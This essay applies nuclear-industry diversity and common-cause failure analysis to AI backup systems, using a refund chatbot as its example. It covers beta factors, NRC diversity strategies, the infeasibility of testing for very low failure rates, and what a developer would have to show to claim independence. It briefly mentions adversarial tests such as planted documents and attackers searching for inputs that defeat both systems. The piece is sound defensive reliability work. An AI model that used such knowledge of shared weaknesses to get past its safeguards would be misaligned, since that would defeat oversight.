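| Beta | Two channels: joint failures per million uses | Three channels: joint failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 20% | 201 | 200 |

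When failures are rare, beta is close to the backup's conditional failure rate, about 10% in this example. The lowest rate in Sheng and Lu's mathematics tests was 59%, so an operator who assumed a beta of 10% for an older version of a model could be far too optimistic.

Even for ordinary equipment, the usual betas have been too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and estimated betas of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and similar equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a standard industry handbook. The results varied greatly between sites, and some had recorded no common-cause failures for certain equipment.

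AI developers have no such handbook, and the figures for valves would be a poor substitute. Valves often wear out at different times, but copies of a program share the same design faults from the start. For the fault that destroyed Ariane 5, the beta of its two identical units was practically 100%.

### How nuclear regulators judge diversity

Preckshot's method doesn't require anyone to estimate beta. The analyst assumes that a common-cause failure has happened and works out what is left:

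1. Divide the plant's control and protection systems into blocks, chosen so that a failure inside one won't spread to the others.
2. Decide which blocks differ enough to count as diverse, and treat the rest as identical.
3. Assume that all identical blocks fail together, in the most harmful way that is credible.
4. Check whether the remaining systems keep the reactor intact and the radiation within set limits.
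5. If they don't, add a different safeguard or document why the plant can do without one.

The online shop with faulty refunds could do the same, assuming that its main model and every related model approve every refund. If ordinary code still holds any refund above $50 for staff to review, customers can't take large sums in a single payment. If the only other safeguard is a second chatbot with the same prompt, the shop has no reliable limit on refunds.

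Preckshot also ranks the ways in which two pieces of equipment can differ, from most to least effective:

1. Different manufacturers and fundamentally different designs
2. The same manufacturer and fundamentally different designs
3. Different manufacturers and the same design
4. Different versions of the same design

An earlier checkpoint is closest to the last item in this ranking. By the same ranking, a simple rule-based program from the main model's developer may be a better backup than another company's chatbot, if that chatbot works in much the same way as the main model. Different manufacturers' names are weak evidence of independence, since two suppliers may put their own labels on the same circuit board.

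Diverse systems also have to be kept separate. Preckshot assumes that systems which depend on each other fail together, however different their designs are. If the operator reached two models from unrelated developers through one login service, both would become unavailable when that service failed.

Plant operators found this guide hard to apply because it didn't specify which combinations of differences were sufficient. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) therefore addresses how much diversity is enough, and sets out three strategies based on practice in nuclear plants and other industries. The last column of the table below gives rough AI equivalents.

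| Strategy | Example | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Different technologies | Sizewell in Britain: a microprocessor system backed up by an analogue one | A chatbot backed up by a person |
| Different approaches within one technology | Olkiluoto in Finland: general-purpose processors backed up by programmable logic chips | A chatbot backed up by a rule-based program |
| Different architectures within one approach | Two different makes of microprocessor | Chatbots from two companies |

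Each strategy also calls for different design companies, different functions or control logic, and different measurements to trigger the protection. None relies on different versions from the same manufacturer.

The strategies are based on established practice and expert judgement, not on measured rates of joint failure. Following one therefore supports a claim that systems have different origins, but doesn't show that they fail independently. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), more recent guidance from the regulator (NRC) for its reviewers, still covers common-cause failures from hidden design defects.

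### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

An operator could test the two systems together, whatever their origins. By the rule of three, showing that they fail together no more than once in a million requests takes about three million trials without a joint failure. A chatbot with a million conversations a day has that many in three days, but having people judge the answers at five minutes each would take about 31,000 eight-hour shifts. An AI grader would be faster, but it might miss the failures it shares with the systems it is grading.

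Testing each system separately would take far fewer trials, but multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Showing that they are independent also takes millions of trials.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. To see one failure, testers would wait on average more than a million years if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are also too weak.

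Their calculations do allow an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the same target would require 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. An AI system that is rarely used, has a narrow task and gives answers a program can check might qualify, but a general chatbot would not.

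The trials also have to resemble real use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that engineers cannot predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another. Testing two chatbots on three million school mathematics problems would therefore reveal little about how they treat a user in crisis.

Repairs also make old results less useful, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be running the program for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. A developer that retrains its model every month has to redo much of that work each time.

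Further testing also brings smaller gains over time, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In one military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

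A backup so simple that it may have no faults avoids part of this problem. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how engineers can reason about pairing such a backup with a main system. Suppose the main system fails on 0.1% of requests, and reviewers put the chance that the backup contains any relevant fault at 1%. Whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which request arrives, so the probability that the main system fails and the backup is faulty is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Both systems can fail on the same request only if this happens, so the probability that they do is no higher.

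The reviewers still have to justify the 1%, which is feasible only for a small program that they can check thoroughly. They also have to consider whether one misunderstanding has made them too optimistic about both systems. The shop could perhaps use this argument for the few lines of code that limit refunds, but nobody could use it for an older chatbot, which certainly has some faults.

### Whether partial diversity is worth buying

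No two AI systems are likely to be fully independent, so demanding independence could discourage operators from buying backups that would help. In the example with a beta of 10%, adding the second channel reduces failures in a million uses from 1,000 to 101. This is a reduction of about 90%, although independence would leave only one failure. In two experiments included in Bishop's review, votes among three programs were, on average, 4 and 13 times as reliable as one program despite common faults.

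This is a good reason to buy a partly different backup, but it doesn't justify calling that backup independent. An operator who plans for one failure and gets 101 may have too few staff to handle them, or may have approved a use that was never safe enough.

Developers can sometimes make two systems fail together less often than independent systems would, by designing them to make opposite errors. Bishop describes pairs of faults in which one program could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two never failed together. The shop could pair a model that sometimes approves bad refunds with a rule that sometimes refuses good ones, and hold the payment whenever they disagree, though its staff would then have more refunds to review.

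A more serious objection is that a very different backup has usually had less testing and may do the job less well. Preckshot agrees and warns that an organisation with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee diversity but make many basic errors that an experienced one would avoid. Some industries outside nuclear power use no deliberate diversity and rely almost entirely on high-quality redundant parts and layers of protection. The NRC attributes the limited use of diversity in other industries partly to constraints on size, weight, power and cost.

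Whether the objection holds depends on which requests the backup receives. Suppose a closely related backup fails on 40% of the requests that the main system gets wrong but only 1% of the others, while a very different backup fails on 15% of all requests. If the trigger flags only requests that the main system gets wrong, the different backup is clearly better. But if the main system gets only a quarter of the flagged requests wrong, the related backup fails on about 11% of them, so it is better. The two backups fail equally often when the main system gets about 36% of the flagged requests wrong. After a full rollback, the backup handles all the traffic, and the related one is much better.

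Regularly running the different backup in shadow mode can reduce this disadvantage. An operator can also give that backup a narrower job, such as refusing unsafe actions, and keep an older version of the main model for ordinary service.

### What a developer would have to show

A developer that claims independence should state a figure, such as "the backup fails on at most 2% of the requests that the main system gets wrong", along with the confidence level and the kind of use it covers. To support the figure, it would need to provide:

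- A record of where both systems came from, including any answers from other AI models in their training data. Outsiders usually can't check this, so an auditor may need to see the data.
- Results for both systems on the same requests, drawn from the traffic the backup will receive, with the number of failures for each system and for both together.
- Enough failures of the main system to set an upper limit on the backup's conditional failure rate, since a low estimate from ten failures means little.
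- Grading by people or systems with no close relation to either model, with people checking a sample by hand.
- Results from deliberate attempts to make both systems fail together, for example with a wrong prompt, a planted document or an attacker who searches for inputs that defeat both.
- A list of the causes the systems still share, and what would limit the harm if each one made both fail.

Evidence of independence applies only to the versions the developer tested. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) concludes that engineers must redo the safety evaluation if new digital components can invalidate the independence assumed in a plant's original licence. For AI systems, training the backup on the main model's answers or putting both behind the same new filter could undermine independence in the same way. Customers of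 hosted models may not know about such changes, because providers can change a system without changing its name.
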